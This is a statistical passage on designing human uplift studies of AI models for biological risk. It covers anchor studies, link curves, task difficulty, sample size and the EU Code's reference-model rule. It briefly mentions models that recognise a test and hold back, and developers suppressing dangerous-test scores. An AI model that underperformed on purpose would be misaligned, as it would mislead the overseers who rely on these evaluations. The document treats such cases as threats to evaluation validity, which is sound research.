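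Box and Draper found that the best distance is 0.62 when bias and random error contribute equally to the total error, and only 0.72 when random error contributes four times as much as bias. Ignoring random error would therefore still lead to nearly the right design, whereas ignoring bias would lead to a very poor one.

In the invented example, the region of interest is scores from 50 to 90, with the upward bend described above. The typical error in this table is the square root of the average squared error over that region.

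| Scores studied | Bias at 70 | Total error at 70 | Typical error from 50 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 0 | 2.5 | no line |
| 60, 60, 80, 80 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 55, 55, 85, 85 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 50, 50, 90, 90 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 45, 45, 95, 95 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 50, 70, 70, 90 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 55, 65, 75, 85 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

For designs with two scores, the best distance is about 15 points either side of 70, or 0.74 in the rescaled units. That is wider than Box and Draper's 0.62 because anchor studies are so noisy. They suggested, while admitting this was imprecise, that a sensible experimenter would typically make bias and random error about equal. In the invented example, the two would be equal only if the truth were 11 points away from the line at 50 and 90. Their warning against very wide designs still applies, though, especially as evaluators collect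 more data. With sixteen studies, the best distance falls to about 13 points.

### A study in the middle

Studies at only two scores can't reveal a bend, so Box and Draper also wanted a design with a good chance of detecting a bad fit. For a given spread, the design most likely to detect one puts one study at each end and the rest in the centre. They thought this was too extreme when there are many studies, because the fit would be poor if the relationship had a second bend.

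With four studies, the arrangement is one study at 50, two at 70 and one at 90. It has the same typical error as the best design with two scores, and a smaller error at 70 than placing studies only at 50 and 90. But its slope estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 0.18 instead of 0.125.

The check is weak, however. Evaluators look for a bend by comparing the average of the two outer results with the average of the two middle ones. In the example, the expected gap is 4 points and its standard error is 5, so a test at the usual 5% level has only about a 13% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 49 studies, or a gap of 14 points. A middle anchor can therefore expose a gross error in the straight line, but finding no bend is little evidence that the relationship is straight.

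Evaluators could also fit a parabola instead of a line. The parabola's prediction at 70 is the average of the two middle studies, with a standard error of 3.5. The parabola is better than the line if the bend is larger than 5 points.

Planners who know nothing about the shape of the relationship can space the studies evenly over the region of interest. Box and Draper proved that this is the safest design when bias is the only concern, whatever polynomial describes the truth. They thought such complete ignorance unrealistic, since most real relationships are fairly smooth. In the example, studies at 55, 65, 75 and 85 have a typical error of 3.8, only slightly more than the 3.5 of the best design. The even spacing should cover the scores that matter for the decision rather than run from 0 to 100.

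### Predictions about stronger models

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) provide some real data on what happens when a relationship fitted to weaker models is applied to stronger ones. They compared 11 methods for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions, using 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models on each. The simplest method takes the model's average on 50 random questions. A slightly more complex one predicts the whole score from those 50 answers, using a regression fitted to other models' full results.

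When the researchers split the models at random, so that the new models resembled the old ones, the regression had an average error of 2.9 percentage points, against 4.8 for the simple average. They then fitted the regression to the weakest half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%. The simple average's error barely changed, at 4.6 points, but the regression's rose to 13.6.

With 200 questions instead of 50, the simple average's error fell to 2.0 points, while the regression's fell only to 11.1. Most of the regression's error was bias, which asking more questions doesn't reduce.

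One prediction-based method still beat the simple average in 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts with the new model's own average on the 50 questions and uses the regression only to adjust for whether the unasked questions look harder or easier. The gain was modest, with an error of 4.0 points compared with 4.6, and nearly disappeared at 200 questions.

A link curve predicts how people perform with a model's help, which is harder than predicting one benchmark score from part of the same benchmark. Evaluators will also have about four anchors, while Zhang and colleagues had dozens of models. Link curves fitted to weaker models are therefore unlikely to do better at the frontier. The method that survived suggests running even a small study of the new model and using the curve to adjust its result.

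### Why harm might jump

SecureBio gives a reason to expect something more abrupt than a bend. Benchmark scores tend to climb predictably, but a tool can become useful quite suddenly when it passes some level of competence. SecureBio's example is coding agents, which spread rapidly as soon as they were good enough for many real software tasks. It thinks it is hard, and maybe impossible, to know in advance where such a level lies in biology or what benchmark score corresponds to it.

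Tasks with several steps also produce steep curves. If a person had the same, independent chance of success at each of the three tasks in the Active Site trial's core sequence, raising that chance from 50% to 90% would raise the chance of completing all three from about 13% to 73%. If a model is useless at one essential step, improvements elsewhere would do little for a novice, and the success rate could rise even more sharply once a new model can help with that step.

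Suppose that 10% of participants succeed with any model below some score, 50% succeed with any model above it, and the harm threshold is 30%. Studies of models that score 50 and 90 would find success rates of about 10% and 50%, wherever the jump lies between those scores. A straight line through those results crosses the threshold at a score of 70. If the jump is really at 55, a model that scores 60 has a true success rate of 50%, but the line gives 20%.

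Under these conditions, evaluators gain little from repeating a study at the same score, because one result with a standard error of 5 points easily distinguishes 10% from 50%. They gain much more from a study at a new score between the two already studied. A study at 70 would show which half of the gap contains the jump, and evaluators who can wait for each result could keep halving the gap.

### Assuming only that harm never falls

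Evaluators who don't trust any particular curve can assume only that the harm outcome never falls as the proxy score rises. Then if one model is safe, every model with a lower score is too, and if one is harmful, so is every model with a higher score. If a model at 60 is safe and one at 80 is not, only the models between them remain undecided, even if the curve bends or jumps. A reader's comment under SecureBio's essay applies this to successive models, arguing that if one model gave people dangerous help, its successor presumably does too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards work.

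The assumption favours studying the highest-scoring model that evaluators still expect to be safe. Suppose they have already cleared models up to a score of 40, and their best guess for the decision score is 70, with a standard deviation of 10. A study of a model that scores 50 would almost certainly find it safe, but would clear only 10 more points of the scale. A study at 90 would clear 50 more points if the model proved safe, but the chance of that is about 2%. Multiplying the chance of a safe result by the range it would clear gives an expected gain of 9.8 points at 50, 15 at 70 and 1.1 at 90. The best choice is a score of about 64, with an expected gain of 17.4 points and a 73% chance of a safe result. This calculation crudely treats every cleared point as equally valuable, but the general pattern doesn't depend on that.

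Because results are noisy, it is better to study a lower-scoring model. If evaluators spend all four studies on one model and want to be 95% confident that the outcome is below the threshold, the average result has to be about 4 points below the threshold. If the true decision score is 70 and the slope is 0.5, a model at 64 has a 33% chance of passing this test, a model at 60 has a 64% chance, and a model at 55 has a 91% chance.

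The four studies needn't all use the same model. If harm never falls as capability rises, the average outcome for models at 60, 62, 65 and 66 is at least as high as the outcome for the model at 60. Evaluators can therefore pool the four results as a cautious estimate for the weakest model. This helps when developers offer each model for only a short time.

A false result does more damage here than in a fitted line, where the other studies dilute it. One mistaken finding of safety clears every lower-scoring model. SecureBio warns that a trial with the wrong participants, duration or difficulty can appear to show no risk when it was unable to detect any. A trial with a strong floor effect shouldn't clear any model, even if its result is far below the threshold.

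### Where the assumption can fail

Benchmark answers sometimes leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. This does little harm if it happens to the model awaiting a decision, since the result is an unnecessary alarm. A leak that inflates the anchor's score is dangerous because it can make a more capable model look safe. If the anchor's true ability is worth 55 but it scores 70, a safe result for it would clear a model with an accurate score of 65, even though that model may be considerably more capable.

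Refusals and hidden abilities cause the opposite problem. A model that refuses dangerous questions gets a low score, so evaluators might clear it by comparison with a higher-scoring anchor. Someone who removed the refusals would then have a more capable model than the one evaluators cleared. A score is also only a lower bound on ability if testers gave the model too few tools or too little specialised training, or if it recognised the test and held back. SecureBio adds that a company could deliberately suppress a model's performance on a dangerous test while the model's underlying abilities grew. If the anchor refuses requests during its own trial, participants get less help than they would from a weaker but more compliant model.

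It's harder to correct for skills that the proxy misses. A benchmark of written biology questions might rank two models correctly on knowledge but wrongly on how well they coach a beginner. The model with the lower score may be better at interpreting a photograph of a failed cell culture, or at noticing that the user has misunderstood an instruction. Models can also improve in ways that mainly help on tests, such as spotting patterns in how the questions are written.

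Evaluators can reduce the first two problems with private test questions and versions of the model that don't refuse. To check for missing skills, they would have to study a lower-scoring model that they suspect is more helpful and look for a reversal. With one study of each model, the difference between the results has a standard error of about 7 points, so a reversal would have to be about 14 points to stand out from noise. Most of the confidence in the assumption will therefore have to come from knowing the models and the test rather than from the anchor studies.

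### The EU's version of the argument

European regulation already contains half of this reasoning. In July 2025 the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons.

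The new model must meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The model's scores on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no reasonable grounds, including known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, to expect a material increase in risk. The developer must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

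A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of its safety report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers don't have to publish summaries for qualifying models either.

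The Code does more than assume that harm never falls as scores rise. It requires every relevant score to be no higher than the reference model's, so a model that is weaker on average but stronger at one dangerous skill can't qualify, provided that some benchmark covers that skill. The condition on known differences covers some of the cases that the scores miss. The Code also requires evaluation teams to have the resources to find and fix refusals that artificially lower a model's score. It has no matching rule for higher-scoring models, so a harmful result for one model doesn't automatically mean that the models above it are treated as harmful.

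Its weak point is that the reference model needs no anchor study. A model can serve as a reference if the developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and reported this to the EU's AI Office. The chapter lists human uplift studies as only one of several possible methods. A model already on the market when the chapter appeared can also qualify without that assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In such cases the comparison may be sound, but nobody has measured the harm outcome at the reference model's score.

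References can also drift. A model that qualifies by comparison can become a reference once it has gone through the remaining steps, and the appendix doesn't forbid a chain of such comparisons. Ten successive minor increases of one point each would add 10 points to the proxy score, which raises the harm outcome by 5 points in the invented example. An occasional anchor study of the highest-scoring reference would catch this drift and would also support the clearance of every model that scores below it.

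If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped. That is probably enough time for more benchmarks and some expert red-teaming. But a developer that commissioned an anchor study only then would be unlikely to have the result in time if the study moved at the pace of the Active Site trial.

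## How hard should the tasks be, and who should take part?

After choosing a model for an anchor study, evaluators still have to choose the task, the participants, how participants may use the model, and how much time they get. These choices set the pass rate, and evaluators learn little about differences between models if nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds. In each arm of the Active Site trial, fewer than one participant in fifteen completed the core sequence.

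### How much each participant reveals

Suppose a participant has a probability p of passing. The odds of passing are p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Statisticians usually measure differences in ability by the natural logarithm of the odds, because percentages are squeezed together near 0 and 100 and log odds aren't. If a better model raises the log odds by a small amount d, the pass rate rises by about p(1 − p) × d. One person's result, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, has a variance of p(1 − p). The information in that result is the square of the rise per unit of d, divided by the variance:

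[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

In logistic regression, the usual statistical model for pass-or-fail outcomes, each observation has a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing (Atkinson and Woods, 2015, *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*). The weight is 0.25 when half the participants pass, 0.09 when 10% do and 0.056 when 6% do. It is also 0.056 when 94% pass, so a task that is too easy (a *ceiling effect*) wastes participants as much as one that is too hard.

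Evaluators can compare two arms by dividing the odds of passing in one by the odds in the other. Each arm adds 1/[n p(1 − p)] to the variance of the logarithm of this odds ratio, where n is the number of people in the arm and p is the pass rate. With 77 people per arm, roughly the size of the Active Site trial, and a pass rate near 6% in both, the standard error is 0.68. The 95% interval then runs from about a quarter of the estimated odds ratio to nearly four times it. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.32, and the interval runs from about half the estimate to twice it. Evaluators would need about 340 people per arm, more than four times as many, to get the same precision at 6%.

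### Percentage points or odds?

Measured in percentage points, however, the floor result is more precise. With 77 people per arm, the difference between two pass rates has a standard error of 3.8 points when both are near 6%, against 8.1 points when both are near 50%.

Which scale matters depends on how the regulator has written the harm threshold. If the threshold is a 30% pass rate on the study's own task, an arm of 77 people with a 6% pass rate is enough to show that the threshold hasn't been reached, because the result is about nine standard errors below it. If the threshold is a doubling of the number of people who can succeed, the same data leave it almost entirely unclear whether the threshold has been reached.

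Even with a threshold in percentage points, the precision applies only to the conditions of the trial. A 6% pass rate among undergraduates working half-days for eight weeks could be much higher if they had a year. To apply a finding to other conditions, evaluators have to assume that some measure of the effect stays constant. An odds ratio is a more plausible candidate than a gap in percentage points, though nobody has shown that it stays constant for this kind of task. An odds ratio of 3 raises a 6% pass rate to 16%, a gain of 10 points, but raises a 30% pass rate to 56%, a gain of 26.

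Pass rates near the floor also make the decision score harder to estimate. Suppose that in the invented example half the participants pass with a model that scores 70. If the pass rate there rises by 0.5 percentage points per score point, the log odds rise by 0.02 per score point. With 100 participants in an arm, the standard error of the pass rate is 5 percentage points, which is equivalent to 10 points of proxy score. If the task were so hard that only 6% passed at the same score, the standard error would fall to 2.4 percentage points. But with the same log-odds slope, the pass rate would rise by only about 0.11 percentage points per score point, so the uncertainty in proxy score would rise to 21 points.

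Where evaluators can choose the difficulty, they should set it so that the harm threshold falls somewhere in the middle of the range of pass rates. Models near the decision score will then avoid a floor effect. A much weaker model may still have one, but this matters little.

### The best pair of pass rates

If the link curve is logistic (S-shaped, with log odds rising in a straight line), evaluators must estimate its steepness and the score at which half the participants pass. The D-optimal design, which minimises the joint uncertainty in both, puts half the participants at each of two scores. Scores near the middle of the curve make each participant's result informative, but they are too close together to estimate the steepness well. Scores well out on either side are far enough apart, but nearly everyone passes at one and fails at the other, so each result is less informative.

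The best compromise maximises p(1 − p) times the distance from a 50% pass rate in log odds, where p is the pass rate. The exact optimum, which Atkinson and Woods also give, is at pass rates of 17.6% and 82.4%. The product is 0.20 at 27% and 73%, 0.22 at 18% and 82%, 0.21 at 12% and 88%, and 0.14 at 5% and 95%. Evaluators therefore lose little by missing the optimum slightly, but a lot at pass rates as extreme as 5% or 95%.

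In the invented example, the curve is shallow, and pass rates rise only from about 20% at a score of 0 to 65% at a score of 100. No model reaches 82%, so the best design places the studies at the two ends of the scale, as it did for a straight line. If the curve were five times as steep, the two pass rates would fall at scores of 55 and 85.

To find those two scores, evaluators must already know the curve. If they study models that score 55 and 85 but the true midpoint is 90 rather than 70, the pass rates will be about 3% and 38%. The design is then 56% as efficient as the best one, so they would need about 1.8 times as many participants for the same precision.

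Chaloner and Larntz (1989), in *Optimal Bayesian design applied to logistic regression experiments*, warned that a design built around a best guess may be inefficient even if the true values are close to that guess. In the approach they proposed, evaluators assign probabilities to a range of plausible curves and choose the design that performs best on average across them. Performance is usually measured by the logarithm of the D-criterion. Suppose the midpoint is equally likely to be 50, 70 or 90. Splitting the participants equally among scores of 45, 70 and 95 is 87% efficient if the midpoint is 70 and 71% efficient if it is 50 or 90. The design at 55 and 85 is 100% efficient if the midpoint is 70 but 56% efficient if it is 50 or 90.

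Wider uncertainty calls for more scores. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) finds that fairly confident guesses barely move the two logistic points, while vague ones lead to three points with unequal shares of the participants. *On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs* (2007) proves that the number of points can grow without limit as prior knowledge weakens, but evaluators with only four studies can't add many. Abebe, Tan and colleagues offer them a more useful finding in *On the Choice of a Prior for Bayesian D-Optimal Designs*: a design built on a wide range of guesses stays highly efficient if a narrower range turns out to be right. Evaluators who are unsure how wide a range to use should therefore choose the wider one.

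### Partial credit

Researchers find it hard to predict how difficult a task will be. Hong and colleagues overestimated success on the core sequence, as the forecasters did, but underestimated it on cell culture. They had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of the internet arm succeeded. Larger pilots would help, and so would outcome measures that stay informative when a task turns out easier or harder than expected.

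One such outcome is how far each person got. If participants end up spread evenly over five stages, and the model multiplies the odds of getting beyond each stage by the same factor, the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.28 with 77 people per arm. A pass-or-fail outcome has a standard error of 0.68 at a 6% pass rate, and slightly more than 0.28 even at the best pass rate.

The weak point is the assumption of a constant factor, because a model may help people start a task but be useless for finishing it, and the harm depends on finishing. Hong and colleagues' data give some reason to worry about this. The language-model arm led at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but not at the final completion of molecular cloning, where the models often produced wrong DNA sequences. An analysis that counts every step equally would credit the models with progress that didn't lead to a finished product.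 The steps also have to cover the early part of the task. The trial's registered "milestones" came so late in each procedure that they couldn't separate people who had made good progress from people who had barely begun.

Another remedy is to split the task into segments and let everyone attempt each one, giving those who fail a segment a ready-made sample to continue with. A task with a 6% completion rate might consist of three segments with pass rates of 40% each (0.4³ is about 0.06). Each segment then provides more than four times as much information per participant as the whole task does. To estimate the completion rate for the whole task, evaluators must multiply the segments' pass rates, which is only right if success at one segment is independent of success at the others. People who are good at one laboratory skill are probably good at the next, so the product would understate how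 many could finish.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The advice to use segments comes from Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Participants had about three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the harmless precursor of insulin. All had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try again, and a specialist briefly helped people who were stuck.

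The apparent uplift among the same ten people depends heavily on the outcome chosen. On the first attempt, three of the five o1 users and one of the five internet users finished all three days, a ratio of 3. After two attempts, four o1 users and three internet users had finished, a ratio of 1.3. When the researchers tested the samples for proinsulin, they confirmed it for three o1 users and two internet users, a ratio of 1.5.

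Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a good task should be, in order of importance, safe, resolving, representative of a real threat, segmented, and objective to score. They call a task resolving if very few people in the control group, or none, can complete it, because a model has no room to help if most of the group succeeds. They thought their own task was not resolving.

This seems to contradict the p(1 − p) rule, under which a control pass rate near zero is worst. The right advice depends on how the model helps. The table shows the expected gap between two arms of 77 people, in standard errors, for two kinds of help and two control pass rates.

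| What the model does | Control pass rate 5% | Control pass rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Triples everyone's odds of passing | 5% → 14%, 1.9 standard errors | 50% → 75%, 3.3 standard errors |
| Rescues one in five of those who would have failed | 5% → 24%, 3.5 standard errors | 50% → 60%, 1.3 standard errors |

A task that the control group can't complete is ideal if the model supplies the one piece of knowledge that some people lacked. If the model instead makes everyone somewhat better at a task with many obstacles, a task that hard hides the effect, and the Active Site result looks more like this case. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making a realistic task harder by cutting the time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples. That works for the first kind of help, but evaluators could easily inflate the uplift by choosing obstacles that a chatbot happens to be good at overcoming.

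### Should uplift studies aim for statistical power?

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that an uplift study shouldn't aim for statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. They say that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, that the outcome is too hard to measure, and that regulators don't currently need a single go-or-no-go answer. The team would rather have a detailed record of the mistakes people make at each step and how they use the AI. While preparing the pilot, for instance, they found without a statistical test that a voice-and-video version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

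One proposed rule of thumb for sample size is to divide one by the probability that the imagined attacker would give up after a recent failure. If that probability is 1%, the AI group would need at least 100 people, which is meant to let the study detect successes that happen 1% of the time. But the chance of quitting is different from the chance of succeeding, and at a 1% success rate, 100 people would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one success. A 95% chance would require about 300 people.

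*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposite position, though it doesn't cite the Los Alamos pilot. Its 33 guidelines tell researchers to calculate the sample size in advance and to require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, ten times stricter than usual, because early studies in a young field set precedents. An underpowered trial can miss a real effect or exaggerate one it finds. The guidelines also recommend pilots to check for floor and ceiling effects, and equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect. In an equivalence test, researchers name in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Ruling out a larger effect is much closer to what an inability argument needs than failing to find a significant difference. Trials that meet the 0.005 threshold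 must be large, with about 170 to 300 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect sizes that the guidelines suggest assuming.

For anchor studies, the guidelines' position is stronger. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random. Developers and regulators also use uplift results for go-or-no-go decisions whenever a developer makes an inability argument. However, an anchor study doesn't have to reach significance alone, because the link curve combines it with others. Its contribution depends on its standard error, and a ten-person study's is so large that it contributes almost nothing. If three people succeed in one group of five and four in the other, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from roughly 0.16 to 45. A large trial can still include the detailed observation that Romero-Severson and colleagues want, and the guidelines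 also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews.

### Who takes part

Evaluators usually can't recruit the people they are worried about. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The practitioners described using students, professionals or subject experts as stand-ins for attackers with quite different motives. They also warned that a study follows one route to a harm, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

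Whether to recruit novices, trained biologists or experts depends partly on how hard the task is. On a long laboratory procedure, novices will tend to score at or near zero and experts near the maximum. People with some laboratory training but no experience of the particular procedure probably fall in between, where each participant provides the most information. A model may also help them most, because they are more likely than novices to catch its mistakes. A regulator whose threshold concerns novices still needs novices in the study, but testing only novices could miss most of the danger.

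If evaluators give each group a task suited to its level, they cannot compare the groups. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience typically did one long coding task each. Any difference in uplift between the two groups could come from the people or from the tasks.

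Participants' skill with AI matters too. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed six months later. Another pointed out that safety decisions usually depend on how well people will use a model some years after its release, while a study measures how well they use it at the time of the study. In the Active Site trial, everyone had four hours of general training, yet 40% of the language-model arm never uploaded an image to a model. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, but Hong and colleagues didn't assign how much people used them, so struggling participants may have asked for more help. Researchers would have to randomise training to measure the effect of training.

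### Refusals and time

Refusals can make a model look less dangerous than it is, in a benchmark or a trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state which safeguards were active during testing.

For an anchor study, the simplest policy is to switch the safeguards off in both the cheap test and the trial, so that both measure the same underlying ability. Evaluators can test the safeguards separately. They also need the developer to keep the model unchanged throughout the study. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cybersecurity study when the same publicly available model began refusing many more requests. The interviewee warned that a three-month study could compare two different systems without anyone noticing.

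A longer study lets more participants succeed, since they have more time to recover from mistakes, and it better matches the situation of a patient attacker. It also gives the control group more time to cheat and the developer more time to change the model. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools at the network level, but four of the 76 participants in the internet group still admitted to occasional use. Recording when each person succeeds, as Hong and colleagues did, captures some information that a single check on the last day would miss.

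### Fix a condition or vary it?

Evaluators can hold a condition at its worst plausible value in every anchor study, or vary it and measure the difference it makes. Fixing it is cheaper, keeps the studies comparable and suits an inability argument, since a reassuring result under the worst conditions also covers milder ones. Refusals are a natural condition to fix. The worst case is harder to identify for participants, because experts succeed most often but may gain least from a model. Training in AI use is worth varying because nobody yet knows whether it matters enough to justify the expense of providing it in every study.

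Varying two conditions in one trial takes fewer participants than running two trials. Suppose evaluators want to compare a model that scores 60 with one that scores 80, and four hours of AI training with four weeks. In a *factorial* trial, they split 160 people into four groups of 40, one for each combination of model and training. Each comparison then uses all 160 people, with 80 on each side, and averages over the other condition. Two separate trials with the same precision would need 320 people, or 240 if they shared one group of 80. At pass rates near 50%, each comparison has a standard error of 0.32 in log odds.

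Equal groups aren't quite optimal for pass-or-fail outcomes. *Optimal Designs for 2^k Factorial Experiments with Binary Response* (2011) explains that the best allocation depends on guesses about the pass rates and may assign no participants to some combinations of factors. But the gain from an unequal split is usually small. For two arms with pass rates of 6% and 30%, the ideal split puts about two-thirds of participants in the 6% arm and lowers the variance of the log odds ratio by only 9%.

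The saving shrinks if the two conditions affect each other. Long training might help only with the stronger model, and then the average effect of training would describe neither model well. To detect this, evaluators must compare the effect of training in one half of the trial with its effect in the other. The difference between those effects has a standard error of 0.63, twice that of the main comparisons, so measuring it equally well would take about four times as many people, which is also the guidelines' rule of thumb. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience or earlier use of language models changed the effect of AI access on cell culture, but with their sample size they could have detected only a very large difference. Evaluators who expect a strong interaction and can't recruit enough people to measure it would do better to give everyone the long training.

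## Is it better to run one large study or several small ones?

Recruiting more people makes a trial more precise but doesn't reduce variation between studies. Two teams running the same trial may get different results because one has a more patient instructor, fresher cells or more science students among its volunteers. Evaluators can average out these differences only by running more studies.

### Two kinds of error

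Suppose a trial gives a model to n people, withholds it from another n, and measures the gap between the two success rates. As an estimate of the average uplift across all trials of this kind, the gap has a variance of

σ²/n + τ²

The term σ²/n is participant noise. For a pass-or-fail task, σ² is the sum of p(1 − p) over the two arms, where p is an arm's pass rate, so it is about 0.5 when half of each arm passes. The between-study variance, τ², doesn't depend on n, and τ is the standard deviation of the true uplift across studies.

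If the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation (τ) of 6 percentage points, splitting 300 participants across two studies gives a more precise estimate than running one. One study with 150 people in each arm has a variance of 0.5/150 + 0.06², or a standard error of 8.3 points. The average of two studies with 75 people in each arm has a variance of (0.5/75 + 0.06²)/2, or a standard error of 7.2 points. Participant noise contributes 5.8 points in both designs because the total number of people is the same, but the contribution from between-study variation falls from 6 points to 4.2. A single study with a million participants would still have a standard error of about 6 points, because adding participants doesn't reduce between-study variation.

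The formulas for the link curve still work, but each study has a larger error. In the invented example, participant noise alone gives each study a standard error of 5 points. If results also vary between studies with a standard deviation of 6 points, each study's total standard error is √(25 + 36), or about 7.8 points. With two studies at a score of 50 and two at 90, the standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.9 points for the predicted harm at 70, and from 5 to 7.8 points for the decision score.

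This assumes that the studies differ from one another. If one team runs the same protocol twice in the same building with the same instructors, it will mostly repeat its own quirks, and the average of the two results will look more reliable than it is. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the studies share, such as the error introduced when every team recruits students because nobody can recruit attackers.

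### The best size for a study

With no set-up costs, the formula would favour a huge number of tiny studies. Real studies have large ones. Suppose a study costs F to set up and c for each pair of participants, one with the model and one without. A study with n pairs then costs F + cn, and a budget of B pays for B/(F + cn) studies. Averaging their results gives a variance of

(σ²/n + τ²) × (F + cn)/B

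Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on n. The term σ²F/n falls as studies get larger, and τ²cn rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

n = √[(F/c) × (σ²/τ²)]

High fixed costs per study favour large studies, and high variation between studies favours small ones. The best study size doesn't depend on the total budget, so evaluators who receive more money should run more studies of the same size.

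Suppose the fixed cost is $1.5 million and each pair costs $5,000. These figures are invented, but with them a trial with 77 people per arm would cost $1.9 million, the same as the Active Site trial. With a τ of 6 points, the best size is √(300 × 139), or about 200 people per arm. The table shows what evaluators could do with $10 million.

| Number of studies | People per arm | Standard error of the average uplift |
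|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 700 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 367 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 200 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 33 | 5.6 |

Precision is nearly the same with three, four or five studies. The bad choices are to run so few studies that almost the whole budget goes to participants, or so many that almost all of it goes to set-up.

Floor effects, like fixed costs, are a reason to prefer larger studies. When a floor effect keeps the pass rate near 6%, the best size is about 430 people per arm, assuming the odds ratio varies between studies as much as it would on an easier task. An evaluator who removes the floor effect can therefore run more and better studies on the same budget.

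The standard errors in the table are for the average uplift across studies of this kind. A regulator may care about one particular setting, such as a small group with a year to work, and the uplift there will differ from the average. If it differs by as much as the studies differ from each other, the error in predicting it from four studies is √(3.9² + 6²), or about 7.2 points.

### How much do uplift studies vary?

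The best evidence comes from computer programming, where researchers have run far more trials than in biology. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on projects they already knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), whereas two earlier trials that they cite had found speedups of 56% and 21%. The 21% comes from Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, who timed 96 Google engineers on one complex task. They cautioned that the effect of Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 might not carry over to other tools or later dates.

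The trials differ in almost everything, so the spread of results could come from the developers, the tasks or the tools. A repeat by the same team is more useful. METR, which produced the 19% result, began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). The estimate for the returning developers differs from the original +19% by about 2.3 standard errors, if the errors in the two trials are independent.

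That swing comes from the nearest thing to a repeat, but it can't be used to separate between-study variation from progress in AI, because the AI tools had improved in the meantime. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and between 30% and 50% of the developers said that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR considers the new data an unreliable signal and suspects that the true speedup is larger.

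### A reanalysis of METR's first trial

With one study, nobody can separate τ, the variation in true effects between studies, from participant noise. An informal reanalysis of METR's first trial therefore borrows the likely size of τ from other fields, using a method from *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman, 2024). That paper analysed 1,635 medical meta-analyses (studies that pool several trials) containing 18,368 trials, and found a median τ of 0.16 standard deviations of the outcome, about half the size of a typical effect. In a simulated copy of the collection, the usual 95% interval from one trial contained the average effect across similar trials 82% of the time, and only 63% of the time when the trial's result was statistically significant.

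The reanalysis applies this method to METR's trial and gets a 95% interval from −55% to +193% for the effect of AI on the time per task, so AI might more than halve the time or almost triple it. The probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

Most of the interval's width comes from the borrowed values, so it shouldn't be taken as a finding about AI. The reanalysis tries five sets of assumptions, and the −55% to +193% interval comes from a set based on economics trials, which draws on just six meta-analyses and 33 distinct studies. With values of τ from medicine instead, the interval runs from −37% to +132%. Also using the typical size of average effects in medicine, which makes very large effects less likely, narrows the interval to between −29% and +70%.

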